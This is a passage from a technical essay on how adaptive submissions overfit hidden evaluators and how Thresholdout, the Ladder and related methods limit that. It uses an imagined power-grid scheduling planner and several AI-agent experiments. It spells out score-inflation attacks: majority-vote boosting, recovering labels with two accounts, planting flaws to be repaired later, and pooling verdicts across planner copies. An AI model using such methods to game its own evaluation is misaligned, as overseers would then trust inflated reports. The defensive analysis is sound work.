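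Each kept list is, by luck, right slightly more often than wrong, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. Blum and Hardt prove that, with probability 2/3, the final list scores above one half by on the order of √(k/n). For 200 submissions and 10,000 labels, the expected gain is about 3 points, though the competitor knows nothing about the labels. They also ran the procedure on 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The leaderboard score rose with the number of submissions, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed at chance.

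The procedure needs only one bit from each answer, namely whether the score reached one half. But an evaluator with a high threshold would reject every random submission and reveal nothing. To use the procedure on the grid evaluator, a developer therefore needs a schedule that scores so close to the threshold that random changes can make it pass or fail. In the earlier example, 100 jobs each have two equally good dates. The developer submits 200 random schedules, keeps those that pass, and gives each job the date that most of them use. If half of the schedules pass, the final schedule's score overstates its quality by about 3.5 standard deviations, compared with 5.6 for the planner that received exact scores for 101 schedules. On 10,000 cases, one standard deviation is at most half a point, so the developer gains less than 2 points.

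Developers can gain more if the plan is a program that reacts to its situation, such as one that reads the weather forecast and moves jobs accordingly. In Gallego's proof, which uses such programs, the developer sorts all possible situations into m equally common groups and pairs them up. For each pair, the developer submits a program that does well on one group and badly on the other, and learns whether it beats a neutral program. The answer shows which group has more cases in the hidden sample. After m/2 comparisons, the developer writes a program that does well on the group with more sample cases in each pair and badly on the other. Its true score equals the neutral program's, because the groups are equally common outside the sample.

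Gallego proves that the measured score rises by at least (σ/8)√(m/n) on average, where σ is how much a program gains or loses on a group. Simulations gave about 0.56σ√(m/n). For 200 comparisons on 10,000 cases, with the largest possible σ of 0.5, that comes to 5.6 points, two thirds of the 8.4 points the upper bound allows.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tried a majority-vote attack on four collections of tests for language models. They submitted routers, programs that send each question to one of two models at random, and then combined the routers by majority vote. The leaderboard showed a score only when a router set a new overall record, a restriction similar to Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm. Even so, in 49% of trials the combined router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The attack took 2,048 submissions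 on one collection and 32,768 on each of the others. They leave open how often ordinary development has the same effect.

A developer needs far less information to inflate a score than to work out which cases the evaluator uses. If the company drew its 10,000 cases from a library of a million, identifying them would take about 81,000 bits, and 200 accept or reject verdicts reveal at most 200. In *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) describe how an attacker with unlimited computing power could recover a hidden sample from numerical answers. The attacker lists every sample that fits the answers so far, then finds a query for which any accurate answer rules out a constant fraction of the list. If the evaluator uses no randomness, roughly n log n queries are enough to force a large error, where n is the number of cases in the sample. A randomised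 evaluator can accurately answer about n² queries. No real developer could work through such a list, and Cohen and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that a well-designed evaluator without randomness can also answer about n² queries from a developer with realistic computing power.

### Counting everyone who shares answers

The margin is correct only if the company counts every answer that reached anyone who shapes the plan. Blum and Hardt note that a leaderboard that keeps a separate count for each team relies on competitors not opening several accounts. Allouah and Duchi treat all developers and the users who request comparisons as a single analyst.

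The grid company should likewise treat the planner, its copies and its developer as one party when they share answers. Suppose ten copies of the planner receive 200 verdicts each. If they share no verdicts, a margin of 8.5 points covers all ten copies, and the developer can safely ship whichever scored highest. If they pool their verdicts, the transcript has 2,000 bits and the margin grows to 26 points. Even if the copies never communicate, the developer pools their verdicts by reading all ten transcripts and then adjusting the copies.

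The transcript should include anything else that depends on the hidden cases. For example, if the evaluator stops early when a schedule does badly, its response time reveals more than the verdict does.

### Errors that the margin does not cover

All these margins assume that the company draws its cases independently from the situations it cares about. If engineers build 10,000 cases from the records of 30 winters, the cases from one winter share its cold spells and storms. In the worst case, the 10,000 cases provide only as much information as 30 independent ones. The margin is then 22 points for a single schedule chosen beforehand. For 200 verdicts, the formula gives more than 100 points, which is no guarantee. Gallego's own loop also had too few cases. With three configurations and ten rounds of one-bit feedback, the margin was 1.33 times the whole range of possible scores. A margin of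 a tenth of the range would have taken about 530 configurations.

The bound also covers only chance errors, which a larger sample would reduce. If April ice is missing from the 10,000 cases because the program that generates them never produces it, drawing more cases doesn't help. A developer may need very few verdicts to exploit such a flaw, since one unexpected acceptance of a risky April job could suggest it.

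## Algorithms that ration feedback: Thresholdout and the Ladder

Bare verdicts reveal little about the evaluator, but a developer who gets only rejections can't learn much about how to improve a schedule. Two algorithms from 2015 return scores while limiting what those scores reveal. Thresholdout reveals almost nothing as long as a submission's hidden score agrees with a score the developer already has. The Ladder releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of self-improving AI systems, still names these two algorithms as the answers to repeated use of a fixed evaluator.

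### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for an analyst with an open data set and a hidden one. To use it, the grid company would give the developer 10,000 open cases drawn in the same way as the 10,000 hidden ones. It would choose a threshold T, such as 0.04, and a budget B, the number of disagreements it is willing to reveal. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Add random noise to T and keep the result secret.
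2. When a schedule arrives, check the budget. If it is used up, give no answer.
3. Otherwise, compute the schedule's average score on the open cases and on the hidden cases.
4. Add fresh noise to the secret threshold for this one comparison. If the gap between the two averages is no larger than the result, answer with the open score.
5. If the gap is larger, answer with the hidden score plus noise, subtract one from the budget, and draw new noise for the secret threshold.

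Suppose a schedule scores 0.94 on the open cases and 0.93 on the hidden ones. Thresholdout will normally return 0.94, which the developer could have computed alone, so the developer learns only that the two scores are close. If the next schedule scores 0.96 on the open cases and 0.87 on the hidden ones, Thresholdout returns the hidden score with some noise added, such as 0.874. This uses up one of the limited number of disagreements the company can report.

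### Why noise prevents overfitting

The noise makes the answers *differentially private*, a property that comes from research on protecting people whose records are in a database. Here it protects the hidden cases. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any single case changes the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most e^ε.

This limits overfitting because the probabilities of the answers hardly change when a fresh case replaces one hidden case, say a cold week with a failed transformer. The developer is almost as likely as before to end up with the same schedule, but the cold week is now outside the sample, so the schedule can't have been fitted to it. A schedule's expected score on a case in the sample is therefore at most e^ε times its expected score on a new case. At ε = 0.01, the measured score exceeds the true score by at most about 1% on average. Dwork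 and colleagues use stronger theorems that bound the chance of a large gap in any single run.

The guarantee holds whatever the developer does with the answers, but it weakens as private answers accumulate. Thresholdout avoids most of this weakening because agreements add almost nothing to it. Replacing one of 10,000 cases moves an average by at most 0.0001. A shift of 0.0001 in the secret threshold would offset that move in every comparison at once, so a single draw of noise hides the case through any number of agreements. A disagreement ends the run and requires a new draw, so the algorithm counts each one against a limit. The number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with the number of hidden cases n, provided that the number of disagreements grows more slowly than n².

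Thresholdout's proven guarantee requires far more data than the grid company has. For 200 queries, five disagreements and answers within 10 points of the true score, with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 7.4 million hidden cases. With 10,000 cases, a bare verdict with a cap of five acceptances has a margin of 3.6 points. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they chose looser ones for their experiment.

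### An experiment with random labels

In the experiment, an analyst tries to predict a label, +1 or −1, from 10,000 attributes. The open and hidden sets have 10,000 examples each. All the attributes and labels are random, so no method can predict the labels better than chance. The analyst keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction on both sets, by at least one standard deviation on each. About 500 attributes pass this check by luck. The analyst then predicts each label by taking a vote of these attributes.

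With 500 attributes, the vote was right more than 63% of the time on both the open and hidden sets. Over 100 repetitions of the experiment, its accuracy on fresh data was 50%. The hidden set failed as a check because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes. When the analyst could consult the hidden set only through Thresholdout, with T = 0.04, the overfitting to it essentially disappeared.

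In a second version, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, and a vote of exactly those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. Thresholdout still let the analyst find a good classifier. However, its answers can be up to about 4 points off because it repeats the open score whenever the gap is below the threshold, so a developer who overfits slightly to the open cases will not learn of it from the answers.

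### Pass or fail without noise

SparseValidate adds no noise and stops after a fixed number of yes answers, each of which means that something is wrong. A single yes-or-no question can require a whole analysis, such as checking whether the ten riskiest jobs differ between the hidden cases and the open ones. With 10,000 cases, 200 questions and a tolerance of 5 points, the formula of Dwork and colleagues allows four yes answers. Unlike Thresholdout, SparseValidate does not give the developer a corrected score after a yes.

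Both algorithms count bad submissions toward a limit, so a planner that mostly produces bad schedules soon reaches it. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) counts good ones instead. A scientist learns only whether each hypothesis passed on the hidden data, and the procedure stops after k passes. If each test alone would pass a false hypothesis with probability p, the chance that any false hypothesis passes in s attempts is at most s^k × p.

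For k = 1, this is the ordinary correction for s hypotheses fixed in advance, even though the scientist adapts after every failure. Every answer before the first pass is "fail", so the scientist could in principle have written the whole list beforehand by assuming that each hypothesis had failed and thinking of the next. If the grid company closes its evaluator at the first acceptance, or after 200 queries, its margin is 2.0 points, the same as for 200 schedules chosen beforehand. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small hidden set to measure how strong an accepted result is, and the company could score its accepted schedule on fresh cases in the same way.

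### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where people want to know how good their best entry is. The host chooses a step η. If a submission's hidden score beats the best displayed score by more than η, the Ladder displays the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it displays the old score again.

With a step of 0.02, ten invented submissions of maintenance schedules would go as follows:

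| Submission | Hidden score | Must exceed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.813 | – | 0.82 (new) |
| 2 | 0.836 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.797 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.851 | 0.84 | 0.86 (new) |
| 5 | 0.874 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.879 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 0.862 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.893 | 0.88 | 0.90 (new) |
| 9 | 0.911 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.924 | 0.92 | 0.92 (new) |

The developer gets four scores instead of ten, and can't tell from the answers that the third schedule was the worst or that the sixth beat the fifth. This stops the planner that moves one job at a time and notes whether the score rises, because each move changes the score by much less than the step.

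Blum and Hardt measure the *leaderboard error*, the largest gap at any time between the displayed score and the true score of the best submission so far. After t submissions, the chance that the displayed score is off by more than ε + η is at most

exp( −2ε²n + (1/η + 2) log₂(4t/η) + 1 ).

The bound holds because the Ladder can release only a limited number of scores. Each release raises the displayed score by at least the step size η, and scores can't exceed 1, so a step of 0.02 permits about 50 releases however many schedules the developer submits. A list of the releases and when they came describes the whole transcript, which limits the number of possible transcripts enough for a union bound over them to give the result. A smaller step gives more precise scores but allows more releases, and the step that best balances the two makes the error proportional to the cube root of log(kn)/n for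 k submissions.

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simplified the Ladder's rule to displaying the best score so far, rounded to a multiple of η, and proved a slightly tighter bound. For 200 submissions on 10,000 cases, this bound guarantees an error of at most about 11 points with 95% confidence, compared with 8.4 points for bare verdicts. But the Ladder's bound hardly grows with more submissions. At 2,000 submissions it is 13 points, compared with 26 for bare verdicts, and at a million it is 15 points, while bare verdicts offer no guarantee. Zheng estimates that reducing the error to 1 point takes about a million cases, leaving out constants and a logarithm. Including them raises the figure to about 12 million for 200 submissions.

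### The Ladder under attack and in a real competition

Blum and Hardt used their boosting procedure to inflate scores on a leaderboard that worked like that of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, and showed every score to five decimal places. They also ran the attack on the Ladder, again with 4,000 hidden labels, but combined only the lists of guesses that had set a record, to make the attack more effective. The Ladder's error stayed within what chance alone would produce for the best of as many random lists as they submitted. Each record makes the next one less likely, so an attacker who submits k random lists gets only about log k useful answers.

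The second experiment tested whether the Ladder would distort the rankings of an honest competition. Blum and Hardt took 1,785 submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle contest to predict the quality of photographs, and recomputed the rankings using the Ladder. Among the top ten, the Ladder swapped sixth and eighth place in the final ranking and reordered fifth to seventh place in the public one. These changes were not statistically significant. Because the competitors had overfitted very little, the experiment shows that the Ladder does little harm, but not whether it prevents overfitting.

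In both experiments, Blum and Hardt used a version of the Ladder that sets its step automatically. A new submission has to beat the record by one standard error of the difference between the two. Zheng found that an attacker can get around this by changing only two labels of the record submission at a time. The standard error is then about 1.4/n, so correcting both labels, which gains 2/n, counts as a new record. A fixed step blocks this attack.

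In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) found an attack that also works when the Ladder uses a fixed step. The attacker needs some cases with known answers and deliberately gets many of them wrong at first. Each later submission corrects a few of these errors, so it beats the previous best score however good or bad its other guesses are. The Ladder then releases a new score, which reveals something about those guesses. In the grid example, a planner could include known flaws in its early schedules and repair one in each later submission.

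Hardt proves that any leaderboard that releases nearly exact scores must have an error of at least the order of n^(−1/3). His Shaky Ladder adds noise to the comparison and to the released score, and reduces the error to the order of n^(−2/5). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error for 10,000 cases falls from 4.6 to 2.5 points. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n, or 3 points for 10,000 cases, prevented most of the harm from a majority-vote attack. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the theory of limited feedback to AI agents that do machine learning research.

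### Multiple accounts and copies of a planner

The Ladder's guarantee applies to one account. Zheng extends it to a competitor with M accounts and finds that the error grows with the cube root of M, so eight accounts double it. A competitor who opens a new account for every submission gets a score every time, so the Ladder provides no protection.

Copies of a planner are accounts in this sense. If ten copies make 2,000 submissions in total, the guaranteed limit on the error is 26 points when each copy has its own Ladder and 13 when all ten share one. The company should therefore compare every schedule with a common record, whichever copy submitted it. Blum and Hardt describe a similar arrangement for competitions, with one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

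Publishing exact ranks without scores can still reveal the held-out labels. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts who changes one predicted label and submits the new list from the lower-ranked account. If that account overtakes the other, the change was right. The attacker eventually learns every label by alternating between the accounts. A company that reports which of two planner copies is ahead could reveal its evaluator's preferences in the same way.

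### The limit near n² queries

Thresholdout and the Ladder both withhold most of what the developer would like to know, and two theorems show that an evaluator can't be much more generous. The theorems concern an algorithm that holds n random cases and has to estimate, for each query, how common some property is in the whole population. If the analyst fixes all the queries in advance, n cases are enough to answer exponentially many. If each query may depend on earlier answers, the best known efficient algorithms can answer about n². Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient algorithm can answer more than about n³. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, later lowered that limit to about n².

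The proofs construct an analyst who finds out which cases the algorithm holds. They use a *fingerprinting code*, a method for tracing pirated copies. A film company can mark every copy it sells with a different pattern. If several buyers mix their copies to make a pirate version, the code still lets the company trace at least one of them. Here the hidden cases correspond to the buyers, and the algorithm's answers correspond to the pirate version. The analyst traces one case, leaves it out of later queries, and repeats this until almost none are left. The analyst can then ask a question on which the sample misrepresents the population. Hardt and Ullman needed about n² queries for each of n cases. Steinke and Ullman used an interactive code that traces all the cases with about n² queries in total.

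The analyst must also stop the algorithm from learning anything from the queries themselves, and does so by encrypting the parts that concern cases outside the sample. The theorems therefore assume, as most of cryptography does, that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also require a very large number of possible cases. If there were only a thousand, a sample of 10,000 could cover them all and the limit would no longer apply. If the description of each case is long enough, on the order of n² bits, Steinke and Ullman prove the limit without the cryptographic assumption, even for an algorithm with unlimited computing power.

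For 10,000 cases, n² is 100 million, far more than the 200 queries a company might answer. The analyst in the proofs also knows the population exactly and can ask any question, while a planner can only submit schedules. The limit matters more for evaluators that answer millions of automated queries.

The theorems do not apply to the Ladder because it estimates only the best score so far. An evaluator that gives only verdicts can also judge more submissions if most of them fail. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) proposes noisy verdicts for buyers who test several sellers' models on secret cases. It estimates that n cases can test about n² models, or more if most fail. The buyer has to accept some wrong verdicts on models close to the threshold.

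### Plans instead of classifiers

A competition entry is a list of labels, and an attacker can change the label for one case without changing the others. The same schedule applies to every case, so a planner has much less freedom to fit it to individual cases. But competitors usually see the test cases and lack only the labels, while the grid company has to hide the cases themselves. The company may also not want to publish 10,000 open cases from the same source, since they would show the developer how it generates the hidden ones.

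Thresholdout can work without open cases. Dwork and colleagues point out that the open score is only a first estimate, and any other estimate can replace it. The developer could submit each schedule with a predicted score from its own simulator, and Thresholdout would confirm or correct the prediction. A one-sided version reduces the budget only when the prediction is too high. The optimiser's curse makes this difficult, because the planner's search favours schedules that its simulator overrates. If the simulator typically overrates the best ones by more than T, almost every submission uses up one disagreement, and a budget of five lasts for about five schedules.

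The Ladder has a different problem because it is designed for submissions that all compete at the same task. The company needs a new schedule every month, and last month's best score is a poor guide to this month's jobs. If the company starts a new Ladder each month but keeps the same hidden cases, each month counts as another account. After a year, the guaranteed limit on the error is about 2.3 times as large. The developer would learn even more from separate scores for cost and reliability.

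### When the evaluator has few cases

If the 10,000 cases contain only as much information as 30 independent winters, these algorithms offer little. For 200 submissions and 30 cases, Zheng's bound is larger than the whole range of scores. Noise at the level that worked in Hardt's simulations would have a standard deviation of 55 points. Closing the evaluator at the first acceptance still gives a margin of 37 points, compared with 22 for a single schedule chosen beforehand.

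The company can get more out of a small set by comparing each new schedule with the current one on the same cases. Most cases will treat two similar schedules alike, which removes much of the chance variation. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, combine such comparisons with bare decisions in a procedure called REUSE. For cases that a system either passes or fails, the smallest improvement it can reliably detect is about

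√(2dL/n),

where d is the share of cases on which the two systems differ, and L grows with the number of rounds and earlier acceptances. Suppose that two schedules differ on 10% of the cases, the planner submits one schedule per round, and the company accepts a 5% risk of error. With 10,000 cases, REUSE can detect an improvement of 1.0 point in the first round and 2.8 points in round 200, after five acceptances. With 2,000 cases, the figures are 2.3 and 6.3 points. When Sun and colleagues let a language model tune a classifier for 200 rounds, REUSE accepted 5.9 changes per run on average with 10,000 cases and 3.2 with 2,000.

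## What giving reasons for a rejection costs

If the company tells a developer that a schedule failed because it leaves a hospital on a single line during a cold week, the developer can repair the fault in one step, but also learns that the hidden cases include that week. Thresholdout and the Ladder release only scores, and reasons can reveal much more.

### From silence to a written explanation

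The counting argument for verdicts works for any kind of answer. An evaluator that can give A different answers reveals at most log₂ A bits per query. For 200 queries, 10,000 cases and a 5% risk of error, the margins are:

| Answer to each submission | Bits per answer | Margin after 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.0 points |
| Accept or reject | 1 | 8.4 points |
| Accept, or one of eight categories of fault | 3.2 | 15 points |
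| Average score, rounded to 0.01 | 6.7 | 22 points |
| One failed case from a library of a million | 20 | 37 points |
| Score on each of five criteria, rounded to 0.01 | 33 | 48 points |
| Explanation of 50 words | up to 664 | no guarantee |

The last row assumes a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Real explanations carry far less information than that row allows, because most strings of 50 words mean nothing and many sensible ones mean the same thing. But it is hard to say how much less, so the company has no useful guarantee if it writes explanations freely. The row for failed cases is also pessimistic. Two hundred named cases are 2% of the evaluator's cases, so a developer who fits a schedule to them alone gains at most 2 points. The margin of 37 points also covers anything the developer could infer from which cases the evaluator named.

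The number of bits in an answer does not measure how useful it is to the planner. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyse a learner that has to find a hidden sequence of steps. Suppose ten jobs have ten possible dates each, and only one combination passes. With bare verdicts, the difficulty grows with the number of combinations, which is 10 billion. If the evaluator also names the first job with a wrong date, which takes only about 3.5 bits, the difficulty falls to the order of 100, because the planner can settle one job at a time. If the evaluator supplies the right date too, it falls to the order of 10. Real evaluators accept many schedules, so the saving would be smaller, but a short answer can still replace many verdicts if it gives the right information.

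### Several criteria, many winners

The Ladder reveals little because few submissions set a new record. Allouah and Duchi studied a setting with several criteria, where a developer submits a system, a user chooses any weighting of the criteria, and the evaluator estimates the best score so far under that weighting.

They give an example with three profiles, which could be three schedules with penalties for cost and for outages. Lower numbers are better.

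| Schedule | Cost | Outages | Equal weights | Outages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the company always uses equal weights, B beats A by 0.1 and C doesn't set a record. If a user may ask only about outages, C beats B by 0.3, so the evaluator has to release something about C as well.

Allouah and Duchi call the largest possible number of such winners the *frontier capacity*. It is the length of the longest sequence of profiles in which each new profile beats all earlier ones by a fixed margin, under some permitted weighting. With five criteria and a margin of 0.1, the capacity is 51 if users may ask about only one criterion at a time. If they may mix the criteria freely, the paper's upper limit on the capacity is 161,051.

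The capacity determines how many hidden cases the evaluator needs. For k submissions and a fixed number of criteria, the number of cases has to grow with log k, as it does for a single ranking. If there are about log k criteria and users may choose any weighting, it has to grow with √k. Going from 200 to 20,000 submissions multiplies log k by 1.9 and √k by 10. The √k rate also applies to answering arbitrary adaptive questions, so with enough criteria, reporting only the best score does not improve the rate.

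To prove this, Allouah and Duchi construct a developer who prepares a long sequence of profiles, each of which wins under its own weighting. The developer adds to each profile a small component that depends on the hidden cases. Because the new submission always wins, an accurate answer has to reveal that component every time. An evaluator that names the winner without giving a score also reveals the component, because the developer can submit two versions of a profile, one with the unknown component and one with a known value in its place, and see which wins. Binary search then narrows down the unknown value in a few more comparisons.

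### Per-task scores on four benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi's majority-vote attack combined random routers between two language models. It produced a false winner in 49% of trials when the leaderboard showed only new overall records. The share rose to 95% under *Pareto feedback*, where the leaderboard showed a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on one.

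| Benchmark | False winners, records only | False winners, Pareto | Routers shown, records only | Routers shown, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% | 2.2 | 1,018 |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% | 2.3 | 529 |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% | 0.008 | 12,964 |
| Open LLM | 61% | 100% | 1.8 | 1,787 |

The last two columns show how many random routers per trial, on average, the leaderboard released any information about. On HELM Lite, which has ten tasks, the first kind of leaderboard almost never responded to the attack, and the second published about 40% of the routers. The combined router did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial.

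The published scores also became less accurate. For each trial, Allouah and Duchi measured the largest gap between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions. The 90th percentile of this gap, averaged over the four benchmarks, was 8.4 points with Pareto feedback and 4.1 with records only.

Requiring a clear improvement before releasing anything reduces false winners, but not enough. When a router on HELM Capabilities had to win by more than half a point under at least one weighting, Pareto feedback still produced false winners in 67% of trials, compared with 8% for a single fixed weighting. Larger margins reduced false winners further but also hid real improvements.

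### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi designed an algorithm for this setting, the Frontier Ladder, which extends the Ladder to several criteria:

1. Keep a set of released profiles.
2. When a new plan arrives, score it on every criterion and find the permitted weighting under which it improves most on the released set.
3. Add noise and compare this improvement with a threshold. If it is too small, release nothing.
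4. Otherwise, add noise to the plan's profile and put it in the set.
5. Answer every question about the best score from the set.

The second step has to consider all permitted weightings, including those that nobody has requested yet. Suppose one schedule has no cost penalty and the maximum outage penalty, and a new one has the reverse. The new schedule is no improvement if the current user cares only about cost, but if the algorithm discarded it for that reason, a later user who cares only about outages would get an answer that is wrong by the whole range of scores.

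The frontier capacity limits the number of releases, and the number of cases needed grows roughly with the square root of that number. The formula contains an unspecified constant of at least 1. Even if the constant were 1, the grid company would need about 65,000 cases to answer 200 submissions on five criteria to within 10 points with 95% confidence.

The company can avoid the problem by fixing one weighting of the criteria before the first query. The evaluator then has a single ranking, however many criteria go into it. A fixed weighting would make a public leaderboard less useful to some of its users, since they want different things from a model, but the grid company is the only user of its evaluator.

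### What silence costs

Detailed feedback can make a search much faster. In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a program in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a text, such as a prompt or a piece of code, to raise its score. On one task, the program reached a validation score of 0.80 after 100 trial runs when it received a separate score for each aspect of the result, but needed about 600 when it received only the total. Its final test score was 86.3 with the separate scores and 82.5 with only the total. If five sub-scores reduced the grid developer's queries by the same amount, they would reveal 3,300 bits overall (100 answers of 33 bits each), slightly less than the total score's roughly 4,000 (600 answers of 6.7 bits each).

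Some of the gain that people credit to giving reasons comes from trying many versions and keeping the best. In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (Mitra and Saluja, 2026), a large model wrote notes to help a small one make customer-service decisions. The small model's accuracy was 70.3% with no notes, 76.8% when the writer never saw its mistakes, and 80.9% when the writer did. Searching without seeing the small model's mistakes therefore produced about 60% of the improvement, although the writer had been told the rules in both cases.

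Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, found a similar share on five benchmarks. Prompts that a model wrote after reading failures raised scores by 8.0 points on average. The gain was 1.4 points when the model wrote prompts without any examples, or 4.5 if the program also tried each of those prompts on a few cases before keeping it. Most of the 8.0 points came from one mathematics benchmark, and the prompts based on failures lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions by 3.1 points.

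Reasons matter most when the evaluator enforces an unstated rule. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one model controlled a simulated robot while another studied its attempts and wrote a library of skills for it. The second model either saw only whether each attempt succeeded or also read the evaluator's code and detailed scores. On nine tasks whose instructions matched the code, the extra information brought no benefit, and the robot succeeded 80.6% of the time with it and 83.3% without. On 16 tasks whose instructions differed from the code, usually because the code required more, the robot succeeded 51.6% of the time with the extra information and 27.8% without.

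In one of the 16 tasks, the robot had to press a blue button exactly twice between two groups of red presses, but the instruction didn't mention this requirement. The model that saw only successes and failures never discovered it. In another task, unused blocks left beside a tower after a failed attempt revealed the unstated rule, and both versions then solved all 20 test layouts. Huang and colleagues also judged the attempts on the 16 tasks by rewritten criteria that required only what the instructions said. Reading the code then gave no advantage, with 45.0% success against 47.2%.

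The grid company can therefore avoid much of the harm of withholding reasons by stating its requirements in the task description. A developer who reads "No hospital may depend on a single line" learns what the company wants without seeing a test case. A planner given the rules may then need little feedback beyond a verdict.

Withholding reasons also leaves the evaluator's mistakes uncorrected. Mitra and Saluja had two AI reviewers read a tool-use benchmark, and the reviewers judged 146 of its 240 test items defective, almost always because the benchmark marks a correct response as wrong. A developer who gets only rejections can't check an evaluator this way. If the grid evaluator has the wrong capacity for one power line, it will reject good schedules that rely on that line, and resubmitting them won't change the result. The developer may conclude that the line is unsafe and plan around it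 for years. The company's staff should therefore review a sample of rejections. The review reveals nothing to the developer unless the company changes a verdict, which counts as another answer.

### Open cases and sealed cases

The company can also divide its cases into an open part, for which it gives full reasons, and a sealed part, for which it gives only verdicts. If it draws the two parts independently, the reasons contain no information about which cases are in the sealed part, so they add nothing to the sealed part's transcript. But dividing the cases leaves fewer in the sealed part, which widens the margin. With 5,000 sealed cases, the margin for a single finished schedule rises from 1.2 to 1.7 points. For up to 200 verdicts with a cap of five acceptances, it rises from 3.6 to 5.0 points.

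Software developers already test AI-written programs in this way. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a system that shows a model 40–70% of the tests while the model writes an agent's instructions. The system hides the rest, which include rephrased requests and borderline cases, such as an order exactly at the refund limit.

The open part can help only with faults that it tests for. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed all visible tests failed hidden ones, depending on the method. One method let the model revise a program that failed a visible test. In one set of 55 programs, all passed the visible tests, so the model revised none, and five failed the hidden tests.

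When a company uses the system in production, TDAD moves a sealed case to the open part after a plan fails it, so that the developer can see what went wrong. This shrinks the sealed part by removing only cases that the plan failed, so the same plan will score better on those that remain. The company has to replace the moved cases with fresh ones before it can trust the score again.

If the cases come from the records of 30 winters, the company should divide them by winter rather than by case. Otherwise, the developer could read about a storm in the open part and prepare for the same storm in the sealed part. With only 15 sealed winters, though, the worst-case margin is 32 points even for a single schedule chosen beforehand. Dividing by winter also doesn't help with errors that both parts share. If none of 200 detailed explanations mentions ice in April, the developer may guess that the sealed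 cases don't include it either.

A stand-in judge can replace the open part. In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) trained a judge on clothing purchases in a simulated shop, where they knew the true scores. They then froze it and used its scores and comments to improve a shopping program for other goods, while the true scores stayed hidden. The resulting programs averaged 0.79 on new tasks, compared with 0.70 when a judge with a fixed rubric gave the guidance. The written comments contributed less. In a separate comparison, the score was 0.687 with them and 0.661 without, a difference Teng and colleagues call uncertain.

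A developer who gets scored examples to train such a judge may learn more than the company intended. In Teng and colleagues' second task, where a program had to push a block onto a target, the judge recovered the exact scoring rule in its first round of training.

### Categories, batches and delays

If the company wants to give reasons from the sealed part, it can restrict them to a short list. *Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) proposes this for programming assignments. Students may use AI freely, but a server scores their programs on hidden tests and limits the number of queries. It returns only a pass or fail, a coarse score band, the distance to the best results or a leaderboard position, never the error on a single test. Leaderboard positions are the riskiest of these because Allouah and Duchi's result for an evaluator that names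 only the winner also applies to them when there are several rankings.

Giving the category of a rejection adds little to the margin if the company also limits how often it does so. A reason chosen from a list of eight can reveal 3 bits. After 200 queries, the margin is 8.4 points with bare verdicts, 8.7 if the developer may ask for a reason only five times, and 15 if every rejection comes with a reason. The developer can save the five requests for the rejections that are hardest to understand.

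Delaying the answers helps by forcing the developer to choose more schedules before seeing any results, though the developer eventually gets the same bits. If the company returns 200 verdicts in four batches of 50, and the developer has to use one of the submitted schedules, the margin falls only from 8.4 to 7.4 points. It falls to 2.2 points if the company announces only whether any schedule in each batch passed, and picks one of the accepted schedules itself after the last batch. The developer then gets only four bits and can't tell which of the 50 schedules in a batch passed.

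### Reasons for a person

The company might give its reasons to an engineer and keep them from the planner. This protects the evaluator only if the engineer doesn't influence later plans. In the robot experiment, the model that controlled the robot never read the evaluator's code, but it used skills written by a model that had. This was enough to raise its success rate from 27.8% to 51.6% on the tasks where the code and the instructions disagreed. An engineer who reads the reasons and then adjusts the planner passes them on in the same way.

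An engineer at the grid company who doesn't work on the planner can read everything, look for errors in the evaluator and send the developer one of eight fixed messages. Only these messages count towards the transcript, and each adds 3 bits. If the engineer later joins the developer's team, the company should treat every case the engineer has read as known to the developer.

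## Working out an evaluator's rule from its verdicts

A developer who gets verdicts without reasons can still learn much of what the evaluator rewards by submitting plans whose verdicts answer specific questions about its rule. The margins given so far limit only chance errors. An evaluator also applies a fixed rule to turn schedules into verdicts, and adding cases does not fix a systematic flaw in that rule, such as the missing ice in April.

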